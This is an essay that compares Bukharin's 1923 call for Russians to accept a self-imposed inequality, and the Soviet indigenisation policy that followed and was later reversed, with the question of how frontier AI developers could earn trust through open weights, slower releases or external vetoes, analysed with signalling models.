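# Giving up advantages to earn trust: Bukharin's 1923 proposal and the credibility of frontier AI developers

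## Bukharin's proposal and the question it raises for AI developers

In April 1923 Nikolai Bukharin, a leading theorist of the party that governed Soviet Russia, proposed that Russians should accept a lower position than the other nations of the new Soviet Union. Russians had dominated those nations under the tsars, and Bukharin thought they could win trust only by giving something up. His proposal is an example of a more general idea, that a powerful actor can earn trust by giving up an advantage that nobody could force it to give up (a self-imposed disadvantage). The idea also applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies ask others to believe that they will use their position well, and they could support that request by publishing their models, releasing them more slowly or letting outsiders overrule their managers.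 It is an open question whether any of these steps would give people good reason to trust them.

The Bolsheviks, Russia's communists, took power in 1917 and inherited an empire of many peoples. In December 1922 they joined four republics into the Soviet Union: Russia, Ukraine, Byelorussia and a Transcaucasian Federation made up of Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan. Stalin (1923), the party's general secretary, counted about 75 million Russians and 65 million people of other nations there in *The Twelfth Congress of the R.C.P. (B.)*. By law the republics were equal and free to leave at any time. The 1923 dispute was about how much this legal equality meant in practice for the weaker, non-Russian peoples.

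### Lenin's notes of December 1922

The quarrel came to a head in Georgia. A group of Georgian communists around Polikarp Mdivani wanted their republic to join the Union directly rather than as part of the Transcaucasian Federation. They clashed with Sergo Ordzhonikidze, Moscow's chief representative in the Caucasus, and in 1922 the majority of Georgia's Central Committee resigned and complained to Moscow. According to *The Search for Ways of Solving National Problems in the First Years of Soviet Power* (Rodionov and Muntyan, 1990), no party committee had done this before. At one point Ordzhonikidze used physical violence. Felix Dzerzhinsky, the head of the political police, led an inquiry and played down the violence.

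Vladimir Lenin, the party's leader, was seriously ill by then. Over two days at the end of December, he dictated a furious response, *The Question of Nationalities or "Autonomisation"* (Lenin, 1922). ("Autonomisation" was Stalin's earlier plan to absorb the republics into Russia as self-governing parts.) Lenin's first objection was that the republics had a right to secede, but the officials who would have to honour it came from an apparatus that the Bolsheviks had taken over from the tsars and "slightly anointed with Soviet oil". With such people in charge, the right would be "a mere scrap of paper". Even if the leaders were sincere, their promise would fail because the people carrying it out had kept their old habits.

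The next day Lenin distinguished the nationalism of a big nation from that of a small one and wrote that members of the big nation commit violence and insult others without noticing it. His examples included the belittling names that Russians used for Poles, Tatars and Ukrainians. He argued that equal treatment from then on would not undo that history, so the big nation had to accept an inequality at its own expense to make up for the inequality that existed in practice. It also had to compensate the others "by one's attitude or by concessions" for past suspicion and insult. He thought it better to concede too much than too little.

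Lenin's practical measures were milder than his language. He wanted to keep the Union. He asked for exemplary punishment of Ordzhonikidze, a new or completed inquiry, strict rules on the use of national languages, and a detailed code against abuses, which only people living in the republic concerned could draft well. He also left open the possibility that the next Congress of Soviets would limit the Union to military and diplomatic affairs and return the other ministries to the republics. He reasoned that the party's authority would make up for the lack of coordination between ministries. Lenin was ready to return the ministries partly because Moscow would keep a less visible form of control through the party, a single organisation centred there.

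He intended to contest the matter at the party congress in April. Rodionov and Muntyan write that he pressed for the papers of Dzerzhinsky's commission and saw its conclusions on 3 March 1923. They add that he asked Leon Trotsky to speak on Georgia for him and, when Trotsky declined, decided to prepare a speech himself. After 6 March his illness left him unable to speak or write. The delegates knew his notes, but the wider party and the public did not.

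### The exchange at the congress

At the Twelfth Party Congress, held in Moscow from 17 to 25 April, Bukharin took Lenin's idea further. He told the delegates that Russians, as the former great-power nation, should put themselves in an unequal position and artificially rank themselves below the other nations, because "only at this price can we buy the trust of formerly oppressed nations". Lenin had written of making up for a wrong, which suggests an obligation that a nation could in principle fulfil. Bukharin's wording suggests an exchange, in which Russians would give up equal standing in return for trust.

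Bukharin was an unlikely advocate. At the party congress of 1919 he had argued that the party should recognise self-determination, the right to form a separate state, only for the working classes of each nation and no longer for nations as such. Lenin had opposed him. Bukharin also did not press his new formula in print. In *The Twelfth Congress of the Russian Communist Party*, an article for the journal of the Communist International, Bukharin (1923) asked how Russian workers could gain the "full confidence" of the other nations, and above all of their peasants. His answer was a ruthless fight against Great-Russian chauvinism, the Bolsheviks' term for the assumption that Russians were superior and entitled to rule. He called this the only way and expected it to take years, mainly because too few local people were trained to govern. He did not mention the inequality in his formula or what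 Russians would have to give up. He may have dropped the idea, or he may have wanted to keep a party quarrel from the journal's foreign readers. He assured them that the congress had adopted its resolution unanimously.

Stalin agreed with more of the diagnosis than his later reputation would suggest. In his report of 23 April he called Great-Russian chauvinism the chief danger and warned that the party could lose the confidence it had won in 1917. He said this confidence had helped the Bolsheviks greatly in the civil war, when the non-Russian peoples quietly sympathised with them and weakened the White generals from the rear. He wanted government in local languages by local staff, a second parliamentary chamber for the nationalities, and factories moved to the poorer republics. Bukhara had already taken one factory, though it could have had four, and Georgia had taken one from Moscow.

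In his reply on 25 April, Stalin accused a group headed by Bukharin and Khristian Rakovsky, who led the government of Soviet Ukraine, of letting the national question overshadow the question of workers' power. He said the party must not offend the non-Russians, but he called it "absurd" to make this into a theory that Russian workers must stand below the formerly oppressed nations. Bukharin, he said, had turned what was "merely a figure of speech" in Lenin into a slogan. Stalin argued that the regime rested on the industrial districts at the centre, while the border regions were peasant country, and that favouring the borders at the centre's expense might crack the whole system.

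He then said that nations had a right to self-determination, but that the working class had a higher right to consolidate its power, and that when the two conflicted "the former must yield to the latter". His example was 1920, when the Red Army marched on Warsaw. He said delegates who were "bowing and scraping" as they made promises to the non-Russians should remember that limit.

Stalin also defended a clause condemning local chauvinism, the nationalism of the smaller nations, which Bukharin wanted to delete. By Stalin's account, Bukharin considered it a little worm beside the Goliath of Russian chauvinism. Stalin replied that Georgians could mistreat Armenians too, and that each nation's communists had to restrain their own side, because people would see a Russian who attacked Georgian nationalism as just another Russian bully. Whatever his motives, this is a shrewd point about credibility,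 since it implies that the value of restraint depends on who exercises it.

Stalin's charge against Bukharin is harder to sustain. Lenin had called anyone who didn't see the need for this inequality petty bourgeois and had gone on to list measures, so he plainly meant more than a turn of phrase. Stalin had a stronger case on the ranking of principles. Rodionov and Muntyan treat the December notes as a real change in Lenin's thinking, but they also quote Lenin from the civil war years as holding that Ukraine's separate statehood mattered far less than the interests of proletarian rule. They also show that Stalin contradicted himself. In 1923 he mocked Bukharin for calling on the party to repent, arguing that it had recognised self-determination since 1898. Two years earlier he had told another congress that the party had already abandoned the idea.

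Rakovsky (1923) took a third position, which had the most substance. In *Discours au XIIe Congrès du P. C. U. S (extraits)*, he proposed transferring nine-tenths of the powers of the Union's ministries to the republics, and the delegates applauded. He complained that the Central Committee had decided in February to leave relations between the republics and Moscow unchanged until the Union's regular institutions existed, but a series of Union decrees followed in March, including one for a committee on concessions that would deal with Ukrainian steel and coal. He said the party could pass ten more resolutions and they would go into the archives.

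The congress passed a resolution based on Stalin's theses. It promised local staffing, laws to protect national languages and budgetary powers for the republics, and it kept the clause on local chauvinism. This led to korenizatsiia, or "indigenisation", the policy of promoting non-Russian languages and officials. *The Affirmative Action Empire* (Martin, 2001) describes how the government created tens of thousands of national territories under korenizatsiia in the 1920s, before Moscow largely abandoned the policy in the 1930s.

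### The terms of the trade

Bukharin said only in general terms that Russians would give up rank. The debate offered several ideas of what that meant in practice: posts, the privileged use of their language, factories, and the powers of central ministries. Some of these sacrifices were much larger than others, and they would fall on different people. A Russian clerk in Kharkiv could lose a job because of a policy that took nothing from the leadership in Moscow. The party was offering a sacrifice on behalf of Russians, who had not voted for it.

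The recipients were the formerly oppressed nations, whose people were mostly peasants. In return the party hoped for their trust. At home, the regime needed the peasants to tolerate it. Abroad, Bukharin saw the non-Russian nations as a bridge to the colonised peoples of Asia, whom the Bolsheviks expected to carry the revolution further. In the same article, he argued more generally that workers in power had to attend closely to what peasants wanted, because a working class that grasped at everything would resemble a miser who loses a slow, sure gain for a farthing today. These concessions were meant to secure the workers' leadership over the peasants. A wary Ukrainian could read the offer to the nationalities in the same way, as a means of staying in charge.

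Some people did read it that way. Rakovsky said Stalin had told him that many people were asking whether the programme for the Union was a diplomatic manoeuvre, and Rakovsky thought that most people in Ukraine, and even more in Russia, believed it was. He had an interest in saying this, but inventing the story about Stalin would have been risky because Stalin was in the hall.

The Central Committee in Moscow could take the concession back. It could promote Ukrainian officials and later dismiss them, or open schools and later close them. Lenin's reliance on party authority left this power intact. Rakovsky's amendment would have made it harder to use, because republics with their own ministries and money would have had the means to resist, though they would still have answered to the party.

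### The same offer from an AI developer

A frontier AI developer could give up three advantages that resemble what the Bolsheviks argued over. It could release open weights, publishing the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run and modify it. The developer would then lose exclusive control of the model and could not recall the copies. It could deploy more slowly, testing a finished model for longer while customers wait and competitors catch up, though it could speed up again whenever it chose. Or it could accept an external veto, giving someone outside management the power to stop a decision, not just advise on it. How much power the developer gives up this way, and how easily it could take that power back, depend on who appoints the veto holders and who can rewrite the rules.

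The assurances a company needs to give depend on whom it hopes to convince. Users want to know that it will not exploit their data or their dependence on the product. Governments want to know that it will obey the law and report dangers before they become disasters. A rival developer mainly wants to know whether the company would use the time to pull ahead if the rival slowed down too. Rival states may care less about the company's character than about its home government, which could take over the technology or direct its use. The company's own staff, who see more than outsiders do, want to know whether the managers would stop if the evidence showed that they should.

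One sacrifice will rarely satisfy all of these audiences. Releasing a model's weights may please users who fear depending on a single supplier but alarm a government that fears misuse. Delaying a launch may reassure regulators, while a competitor sees only an opportunity to gain ground. The Bolsheviks had the same difficulty. Stalin worried about the industrial workers at the centre, while Rakovsky worried about Ukrainian peasants and opinion in the West. When Rakovsky asked the congress to address the West as well as the East, Stalin objected that people cannot face two ways at once.

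The comparison is weak in several places. No other nation in the Union could have taken Russia's place if Russians had stepped back. A frontier developer has several competitors, and if it slows down or restricts itself, it may lose some of its customers, staff and influence to a company that has not. The public could then be worse off because of the first company's restraint. Stalin's warning about a crack in the system is somewhat similar, since the Soviet state had enemies abroad, but he feared that the regime would collapse, not that a similar one would replace it.

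Russia was also answering for the past. Everyone at the congress knew what the tsarist state had done and to whom, so the delegates could at least argue about how much Russia should give up to make amends. Developers have past grievances to answer too, over copyright and privacy for instance, but people mostly ask what they will do with systems more powerful than any they now have. There is no past injury by which to judge how much a developer should give up to address that concern, and a company could give up a great deal and still leave people unsure what it will do.

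An AI developer can make promises that others can enforce, which the Bolsheviks could not. They controlled the courts, the police and the army, so nobody in the country could hold them to a promise. A company is subject to a state, so it can sign a contract that a court will enforce or accept a law it cannot repeal. How much this helps depends on whether the state is willing to act against the company and on what the state wants from the technology.

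### Showing intentions and limiting actions

When Bukharin spoke of buying trust, he conflated two things that a sacrifice can do. One is to show what someone intends. Suppose a Russian official in Kyiv spends his evenings learning Ukrainian, although he could keep his post without it. Someone who despised the language, or who expected the policy to end within a year, would be less likely to take the trouble, so the official's effort gives his neighbours some evidence of his intentions. Economists and political scientists call this a costly signal: an action that reveals intentions because someone with other intentions would find it too burdensome. The signal doesn't restrict what the official does later, and he can still vote to close the Ukrainian schools next spring.

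A sacrifice can also limit what someone can do later. If Ukraine collects its own taxes and appoints its own ministers, Moscow will find it harder to interfere, whatever its motives. An arrangement that prevents or penalizes breaking a promise is called a commitment device. It may reveal little about motives, since a government might agree to it under pressure, but it is valuable because the weaker side no longer has to guess at them.

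The distinction matters because a person may make a promise without meaning it, or may mean it and later change his mind, come under pressure or lose office. Evidence of good intentions helps with the first problem but does little about the second. Lenin's concern for the Georgians, for example, was probably genuine, but by the time the congress met he could not speak and other people were deciding what his notes meant.

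A developer that delays a model for six months loses revenue it will not recover, and observers may reasonably take that as a sign of how it weighs safety against revenue. But the delay does not commit it to holding back the next model. A veto held by people whom the managers cannot dismiss would restrain the company however its managers weigh safety, even under a careless successor. Publishing a model's weights provides some evidence of the company's priorities and some constraint on its decisions. The company cannot withdraw the published model, but it remains free to keep the next one closed.

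## The Soviet experience after 1923

Bukharin lost the argument at the congress, but the party then did much of what he had asked for. Under korenizatsiia, Russians were the only nation in the Soviet Union that did not qualify for preference in jobs and education. They had no communist party or republic of their own and shared a federation with many other peoples. Martin (2002), in *The Soviet Nationalities Policy in the 1930s*, writes that the Soviet leadership asked Russians to accept formal inequality so that the other nations would not feel they were living in a Russian empire. The ten years after the congress are therefore the closest thing to a trial of Bukharin's idea. They ended in mass arrests and a partial return to Russian primacy.

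### What Moscow gave up and what it kept

The party created national territories as small as a village or even a single collective farm. It tried to staff their offices and schools with local people, and it told the Russians who worked there to learn the local language. In Ukraine, decrees of July and August 1923 set deadlines for schools to switch to Ukrainian and required officials to introduce it at every level of government. The congress had ranked Russian chauvinism as the chief danger, and the party made this ranking a standing rule, which Martin calls the "greater danger" principle. A Ukrainian or Tatar official could cite it against a Russian who obstructed the policy.

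Stalin (1923) was just as clear about the limits in *Fourth Conference of the Central Committee of the R.C.P.(B.) with Responsible Workers*, the record of a meeting that June with officials from the republics. The Union would keep war, foreign affairs, foreign trade, transport and the post. The republics would get more freedom over their budgets, but only within a share that Moscow allotted. Ukraine's leaders had asked to keep ministries of foreign affairs and foreign trade that would follow Moscow's directions, and to give the new chamber of nationalities a standing body with legislative powers. The leadership refused both requests. It did plan national army units, but the party would control the choice of commanders.

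The party itself stayed centralised. Palko (2020) points out in *Debating the Early Soviet Nationalities Policy* that since 1919 the central committees of the republics had ranked as regional committees of the Russian party. Moscow also controlled the secret police and could appoint its chief in Ukraine.

Stalin was frank about the purpose of the concessions, telling the June meeting that officials should recruit "more or less loyal" local intellectuals to "assimilate and Sovietise them in the course of the work itself". He also defended his patience with Validov, a Bashkir leader who had since joined the Basmachi, anti-Soviet rebels in Central Asia. He said the party would have lost a whole group of Validov's colleagues if it had broken with him early. Two delegates from Turkestan, Khojanov and Ikramov, complained that only the signboard had changed there since the tsars. Stalin replied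 that if they were right, the Basmachi were right too.

### Ukraine from 1923 to 1932

Ukraine was the most important test. It had a developed national movement, had recently been independent and bordered Poland. Ukrainians were a large majority of its people, but they held only about a third of official posts in 1923 and made up less than a quarter of the party. The table below gives Palko's figures for officials and party members, and also shows how far the Ukrainian language spread.

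| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainians among government officials | 35% (1923) | 54% (1926) |
| Ukrainians in the Communist Party of Ukraine | 24% (1922) | 53% (1930) |
| Ukrainians on its Central Committee | 16% (1924) | 43% (1930) |
| Primary schooling in Ukrainian | 80% (1926) | 88.5% (1933) |
| Vocational and higher education in Ukrainian | 19% (1923) | 69% (1929) |
| Copies of books in Ukrainian | about 25% (1923) | 60% (1928) |
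| Newspapers in Ukrainian | almost none (1922) | 373 of 426 (1933) |

These are large changes for so short a time, though part of the rise in the party came from peasants moving to the towns and joining. The totals also overstate the policy's success. The government declared that its staff had completed the switch to Ukrainian on 1 January 1926, but they never had. *Breaking the Tongue* (Pauly, 2014) describes a test of teachers' Ukrainian and their grasp of the approved national culture, with dismissal as the final penalty. The rule was clear, but local authorities had to devise the test themselves, and few teachers took it on time. Russian remained the main language in industry, politics and academic life.

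The Ukrainians who rose under the policy soon asked for more. In 1925 Oleksandr Shumsky, the commissar for education, complained about the slow pace. He blamed Lazar Kaganovich, a protégé of Stalin who had become head of the Ukrainian party that March, and proposed replacing him with a Ukrainian. Stalin answered in a letter to Kaganovich in April 1926. He accepted Ukrainian for the party and the civil service, but argued that forcing it on Russian-speaking workers would be national oppression and might provoke them into anti-Ukrainian chauvinism. Shumsky soon lost his post.

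In 1928 the economist Mykhailo Volobuev wrote in a party journal that Russia was exploiting Ukraine as a colony and that the state spent a third of Ukraine's taxes elsewhere. He too lost his post. Shumsky had wanted a say in who led the party and Volobuev a say in how the state used its money, but Moscow had never offered either.

The secret police were suspicious even of people who cooperated. Palko describes a September 1926 report in which they concluded that nationalists had given up hope of overthrowing Soviet power and had turned to "cultural work" as a new weapon. By that reasoning, a Ukrainian who accepted the party's invitation to run a school or edit a journal might be an infiltrator, and good behaviour could not prove otherwise.

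Many Russians also disliked the policy. Rysakov (1930) collected examples in *Practice of Chauvinism and Local Nationalism*, written for a Soviet journal. Teachers in the Belorussian town of Polotsk refused to teach in Belorussian, saying it would keep their pupils ignorant. Managers at a Tashkent factory paid Uzbeks less than equally skilled Russians. In Turkmenistan, a Russian foreman mocked Turkmen workers, and the prosecutor handling his case decided that only the local nationality could be guilty of chauvinism in the national republics.

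Rysakov was writing for a campaign against class enemies and picked striking cases, so his examples do not show how common such conduct was. His hiring figures are more persuasive because they reflected badly on the party he was defending. Party and state bodies in Uzbekistan had ordered the main institutions to become entirely Uzbek by September 1930, but the Uzbek share fell from 23.5% in March 1928 to 22.6% at the deadline. In the Crimea, 7 of the 107 officials in the finance ministry were Tatars.

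The Soviet leadership intended the small national territories to calm ethnic conflict by giving each group a place of its own, but Martin found in the archives that they made conflict considerably worse. Drawing a border around a village made some of the people inside it a minority, and the smaller the units became, the more people had reason to fear becoming one. The worst conflict occurred where disputes over territory coincided with disputes over land, above all in Kazakhstan.

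### The reversal of 1932 and 1933

Moscow had been generous to Ukraine partly to win over Ukrainians abroad. Martin calls this the Piedmont Principle, after the state that led the unification of Italy. If Ukrainians in Poland saw their language flourishing on the Soviet side, they might want to join, and the Soviet Union could expand westward. But Ukrainians abroad could also influence Soviet Ukraine. The communists of western Ukraine, whom Moscow financed to weaken Poland, supported Shumsky when he fell from power. This happened during the war scare of 1926 and 1927, when Soviet leaders expected an attack led by Poland. From then on, in Palko's account, the leadership treated korenizatsiia as a matter of national security.

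Collectivisation, the drive to force peasants into collective farms, led to a crisis in Ukraine. By the summer of 1932 the republic was sliding into famine, and its peasants were resisting the state's demands for grain. On 11 August Stalin wrote confidentially to Kaganovich that without an effort to improve the situation "we may lose Ukraine". He believed that the Polish leader Józef Piłsudski had many agents there and that the Ukrainian party was full of unreliable people. Martin thinks Stalin was wrong to blame nationalism for the resistance, but Stalin acted on that belief.

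Martin lists four conclusions Stalin had reached by the end of that year. Support for national cultures had failed to defuse nationalism and had sometimes strengthened it, since communists in the republics used the policy to defend local interests against Moscow. The policy had also increased opposition to collectivisation, given foreign states a way to influence minorities along the border, and angered Russians, particularly those in the party.

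On 14 December 1932 Stalin and Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of the government, signed a resolution on grain deliveries that also dealt with language. Shapoval (2008), in *The Holodomor*, reports that it called for the "correct implementation of Ukrainization" and a fight against supporters of Symon Petliura, a leader of the Ukrainian state that the Bolsheviks had defeated. The authorities then ended Ukrainisation in the districts of Russia where many Ukrainians lived. In January 1933 Moscow sent Pavel Postyshev to Ukraine as the party's second secretary, along with a new police chief.

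Within a year officials had dismissed 4,000 teachers as class enemies, along with every provincial director of education and 18 of the 29 heads of teacher-training institutes. They expanded the network of Russian schools and brought Ukrainian spelling closer to Russian. In November 1933 the Ukrainian party resolved that the main danger "at the present moment" was Ukrainian nationalism, reversing the greater danger principle in the republic where it had mattered most.

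Postyshev accused Mykola Skrypnyk, Shumsky's successor, of sheltering nationalist wreckers, even though Skrypnyk had accepted Stalin's limits. The Ukrainian party's leadership considered drafts of his confession four times in the summer of 1933 and found each inadequate. On 7 July he walked out of the leadership's meeting and shot himself in his office. The novelist Mykola Khvylovy, a communist who had urged Ukrainian writers to look to Europe rather than Moscow, had killed himself in May after seeing the famine in the countryside.

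The arrests had begun earlier. Palko estimates that police arrested about 30,000 people, many of them teachers, in connection with the Union for the Liberation of Ukraine, an alleged conspiracy that was the subject of a show trial in 1930. Martin cautions that the state staged similar trials of Russian intellectuals in those years, so these first arrests may have had more to do with class than with nationality. The later arrests are harder to explain that way. By Shapoval's incomplete count, the authorities repressed 71 Ukrainian writers between December 1932 and May 1937. Émigré writers calculated in 1954 that 259 Ukrainian authors had been in print in 1930 and only 36 after 1938.

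Even so, Martin argues that Moscow cut korenizatsiia back and stopped advertising it, rather than abolishing it as is commonly believed. By 1939 only 51 national territories remained, but the state went on promoting local elites and national identities in them, most durably in the republics of Central Asia and the Caucasus. The position of the Russians, however, changed everywhere. Official propaganda now praised them as first among equals and later as an elder brother.

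### Three explanations

Moscow could take back the concessions it had made, as Postyshev's arrival in Ukraine with a new police chief showed. But that power doesn't explain why Moscow chose to use it. Moscow had the same power throughout the 1920s, when it was expanding the policy, and over Uzbekistan, where it cut back much less.

The motive explains the timing better. Soviet leaders offered the concessions to prevent separatism, win over the peasants and attract people across the border. By 1932 Stalin believed that in Ukraine they were having the opposite effect on all three counts. Kazakhstan also had a catastrophic famine and severe ethnic conflict, but Shapoval notes that the change in nationality policy set Ukraine apart from it, so famine alone did not produce the reversal. Ukraine also bordered Poland, and Stalin feared losing Ukraine. A leader who makes a concession because it is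 useful will reconsider it when it stops being useful, and a recipient who knows the reason can foresee this.

Still, a concession made out of self-interest can last. Moscow kept promoting local elites where it continued to find them useful. The risk to the recipient is greater when the interest can change quickly, as the cross-border aim could because it depended on relations with a hostile neighbour.

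The third explanation is that Russians never accepted the sacrifice, which the leadership had imposed on them. Those who had to carry out the policy often lost by it, and they could delay a language test or leave a hiring target unmet without openly opposing it. Resentment therefore weakened the policy in practice long before Moscow changed it. But resentment can't explain the pattern of the cuts, because Russians in Tashkent and on the Kazakh railways were at least as resentful as those in Kharkiv. It explains much better why the regime also restored Russians to a place of honour. That removed a grievance among the people on whom the regime most relied, though it did nothing to bring in grain or secure the border.

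The three explanations work together. Moscow's unchecked power made the reversal possible, its fears about grain and Poland determined where it was harshest, and Russian resentment helped shape what replaced the policy. This interpretation rests on one case, in which famine, collectivisation and the threat of war all arrived within a few years of each other. Historians also disagree about the famine. Martin considers it the result of reckless policy rather than intentional genocide, while Shapoval stresses that the regime used it to crush Ukrainian national life and barred private individuals from bringing food into Ukraine, a ban it imposed on no other republic.

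The Soviet Union was a dictatorship, so its experience cannot show how a concession would turn out if someone outside the regime could enforce it. The closest parallel among AI developers is a company whose managers appoint their own overseers and can dismiss them.

Some of the concessions proved very hard to reverse. Moscow could dismiss teachers and abolish village territories, but it had taught millions of people that they belonged to distinct nations with a right to govern themselves. It kept teaching them this while also telling them that Russians were their superiors. Martin thinks that combination was very likely to make people feel they lived in an empire. He thinks this feeling was important when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, though he does not claim that it made the collapse likely.

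### Signs of trust

It is hard to tell whether the concessions earned any trust in the meantime, because nobody polled Ukrainian peasants in the 1920s. Police reports on the popular mood are the nearest substitute, but Martin could not use the main police archives for his book. Growth in party membership is a poor guide because the party controlled careers, which gave people good reason to join whatever they thought of it. Peasant resistance to grain seizures is also weak evidence about the language policy, since Russian peasants resisted the seizures too.

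One of the few surviving remarks is a note that someone passed to the speaker at a party meeting in Samarkand in 1930. Its writer complained that Uzbeks sat at the head of institutions and drove the coaches while "the work is directed by the Russians". The speaker was Ikramov, by then secretary of the Uzbek party, who had made much the same complaint to Stalin seven years earlier. Rysakov printed the note as an example of slander. The writer had noticed the new appointments but was unimpressed, because Russians still held the powers that mattered.

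The best evidence that some people trusted Moscow is that they took the risk of moving to Soviet Ukraine. In the early 1920s the Soviet authorities offered an amnesty to political émigrés who were willing to help build the new state, and some returned to Ukraine. Others came from Galicia, the Ukrainian region under Polish rule. Unlike a peasant or a clerk in Kharkiv, these people could have stayed away. After the trial of 1930, prosecutors targeted many of the returned émigrés, and in 1933 the police chief in Ukraine ordered his men to pay special attention to party members who had arrived from abroad.

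## Signalling theory: when a sacrifice reveals intentions

The émigrés who moved to Soviet Ukraine in the 1920s could see that Moscow was opening Ukrainian schools and promoting Ukrainian officials. But a leadership that only wanted to keep Ukraine quiet would have done the same as one that meant to share power. To tell the two apart, the émigrés needed a concession that a sincere leadership would make and a cynical one would refuse. Economists and political scientists have studied when such a concession exists, mostly for job applicants and states, but the reasoning also applies to companies.

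### From job applicants to distrustful states

The simplest model has a sender and an observer. The sender is either trustworthy or untrustworthy and knows which. The observer does not know, but starts with a prior probability that the sender is trustworthy. The sender can make a sacrifice that the observer can see. If the observer then trusts the sender, the sender receives a reward, such as a job, a contract or lighter supervision.

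*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) applied this to an employer who cannot tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them. In its example, poor workers produce 1 and good workers produce 2. Both can buy education, which in the model adds nothing to their output. An amount y of education costs a poor worker y and a good worker y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required amount, y\*, and 1 to everyone else.

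A poor worker who meets the requirement y\* ends up with 2 − y\*, which is worse than the wage of 1 for not meeting it if y\* is more than 1. A good worker who meets it ends up with 2 − y\*/2, which is better than 1 if y\* is less than 2. So if the requirement is between 1 and 2, all the good workers and none of the poor ones meet it, which confirms the employer's belief that educated workers are better.

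The result depends on the difference in cost, because if education cost both groups the same, Spence points out, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. The same reasoning gives a general rule, called the separating condition, that the trustworthy type must lose less from the sacrifice than it gains from being trusted, and the untrustworthy type must lose more than it would gain.

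Even a signal that works can be wasteful. A requirement of 1.1 sorts the workers as well as one of 1.9, but good workers pay more to meet the higher one. Suppose half the workers are good and half are poor. With no signalling, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With a requirement of 1.5, good workers are left with 1.25 after the cost of signalling and poor workers get 1, so both groups are worse off than with no signalling. A public that demands ever larger sacrifices from AI developers could likewise suffer losses, such as delayed products, without learning anything more.

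Spence's employer also hires many people and soon finds out how well they work, and so can correct mistaken beliefs. Anyone judging frontier AI developers has only a handful of companies to compare, and the abuse people fear most may be one no company has yet had the chance to commit.

Trust between states is also difficult because a hostile state that wins trust can exploit it. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that states can reassure each other if trustworthy ones are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out his model with simple numbers. Two states each decide whether to cooperate. If neither does, both get 0. A state that cooperates while the other exploits it gets −1. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other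 side, while a hostile state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploitation. In a single encounter, a hostile state never cooperates, and a benign state cooperates only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to be benign.

Kydd's solution is to have the states meet twice, with different stakes each time. Suppose each state gives the other only a 20% chance of being benign. A benign state may still risk cooperating in the first round, because if the other does the same they can cooperate in the second. A hostile state may also cooperate at first so that it can exploit its partner later. With the payoffs above, this can be worthwhile if the first round's stakes are less than 40% of the second's, because the hostile state gives up little now to gain more later. If the first round's stakes are more than about 67% of the second's, even a benign state finds the risk too great. Between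 those limits, only benign states cooperate in the first round, so they can recognise each other.

Such a range exists however low trust is. This is Kydd's reply to offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other because any gesture is either too small to be informative or too dangerous to make. The reply is mathematically correct, but the range shrinks quickly as trust falls. If a state has a 10% chance of being benign, the first round's stakes must be between 20% and 25% of the second's, and real governments do not know their payoffs that precisely. When Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory, they found the effect, but it was weaker than predicted.

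In the model, an AI developer does better to start with a concession of moderate importance. Letting outsiders block the release of a minor product would reveal little, because an opportunistic company could easily do the same. But an honest company might reasonably fear that outsiders would misuse immediate control over its most valuable AI system. Giving them control over one substantial product line, with more to follow if both sides behave well, avoids both problems.

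### An example with two developers

Imagine two AI developers, a restrained one that would not abuse the trust of its customers and of governments, and an opportunist that would. Being trusted is worth 10 to the restrained developer. It is worth 14 to the opportunist, which would gain the same 10 and expects another 4 from abusing the trust, perhaps by using customers' confidential data to compete with them.

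Suppose first that each developer can give up a sum of money, for instance by delaying a launch, and that the loss is the same for both. The restrained developer will accept any loss below 10 and the opportunist any loss below 14, so the opportunist would accept every loss that the restrained developer would. The table shows what each gains or loses overall if observers respond to the sacrifice with trust.

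| Sacrifice | Restrained developer | Opportunist | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 8 for each | +2 | +6 | Both |
| Loss of 12 for each | −2 | +2 | Only the opportunist |
| Loss of 16 for each | −6 | −2 | Neither |
| Veto costing 2 and 15 | +8 | −1 | Only the restrained developer |

Only the untrustworthy company would be willing to accept a loss of 12. Once observers realised this, they would stop rewarding the sacrifice, and no company would make it.

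Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, reach the same conclusion about states. They consider a United States about to acquire AI powerful enough to threaten its rivals' survival. Those rivals might attack first to prevent this. Both a restrained and an aggressive United States would want to avoid that attack, but the aggressive one would want it more, because it would also gain the chance to dominate. It would therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained United States would make.

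In the last row of the table, each developer can give outsiders a veto over how it uses its clients' data and its strongest models. Either company would lose 2 from slower decisions. The restrained developer would lose nothing else, because it never wanted to do what the outsiders would forbid. The opportunist would also lose the 4 it hoped to gain by abusing trust, and another 9 because the outsiders would stop practices it already carries on quietly. Its total loss would be 15, which is more than trust is worth to it, so it refuses.

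The signal depends on the further 9. If the veto blocked only the abuse of trust, the opportunist would lose 6 and would accept the veto to keep the other benefits of being trusted. Observers would learn nothing about its intentions, although the veto would protect them from the abuse while it lasted.

The size of a sacrifice thus matters less than whether it removes something that only an untrustworthy actor would want. The restrained developer loses only 2 from the veto, but observers learn more from it than from a loss of 9 that both companies would accept.

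Moscow's concessions after 1923 were weak evidence by this standard, because a cynical leadership could have granted Ukrainian schools and promotions about as easily as a sincere one. Rakovsky's plan to strengthen the republics' own ministries would have been a better test, because a leadership that wanted control would have given up much of what it was after, and one that wanted equality only some coordination. The refusal of that plan was a bad sign but not proof of bad faith, since sincere leaders who feared an invasion might also have refused it.

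The example assumes that an opportunist values trust more than an honest company does, but an impatient opportunist may not. Managers who plan to sell their shares within a year gain little from a reputation whose benefits arrive over ten years. Suppose trust is worth only 6 to such a company. It would then refuse a loss of 8 that the restrained developer would still accept, and this would distinguish the two. Giving up money can therefore separate a restrained developer from an impatient opportunist, but not from a patient one that is waiting until it has more power to abuse.

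### Partial evidence

Some honest companies will refuse a reasonable sacrifice and some opportunists will make it, so few real sacrifices separate the two types completely. Observers can still learn something from a sacrifice if honest companies make it more often than opportunists do.

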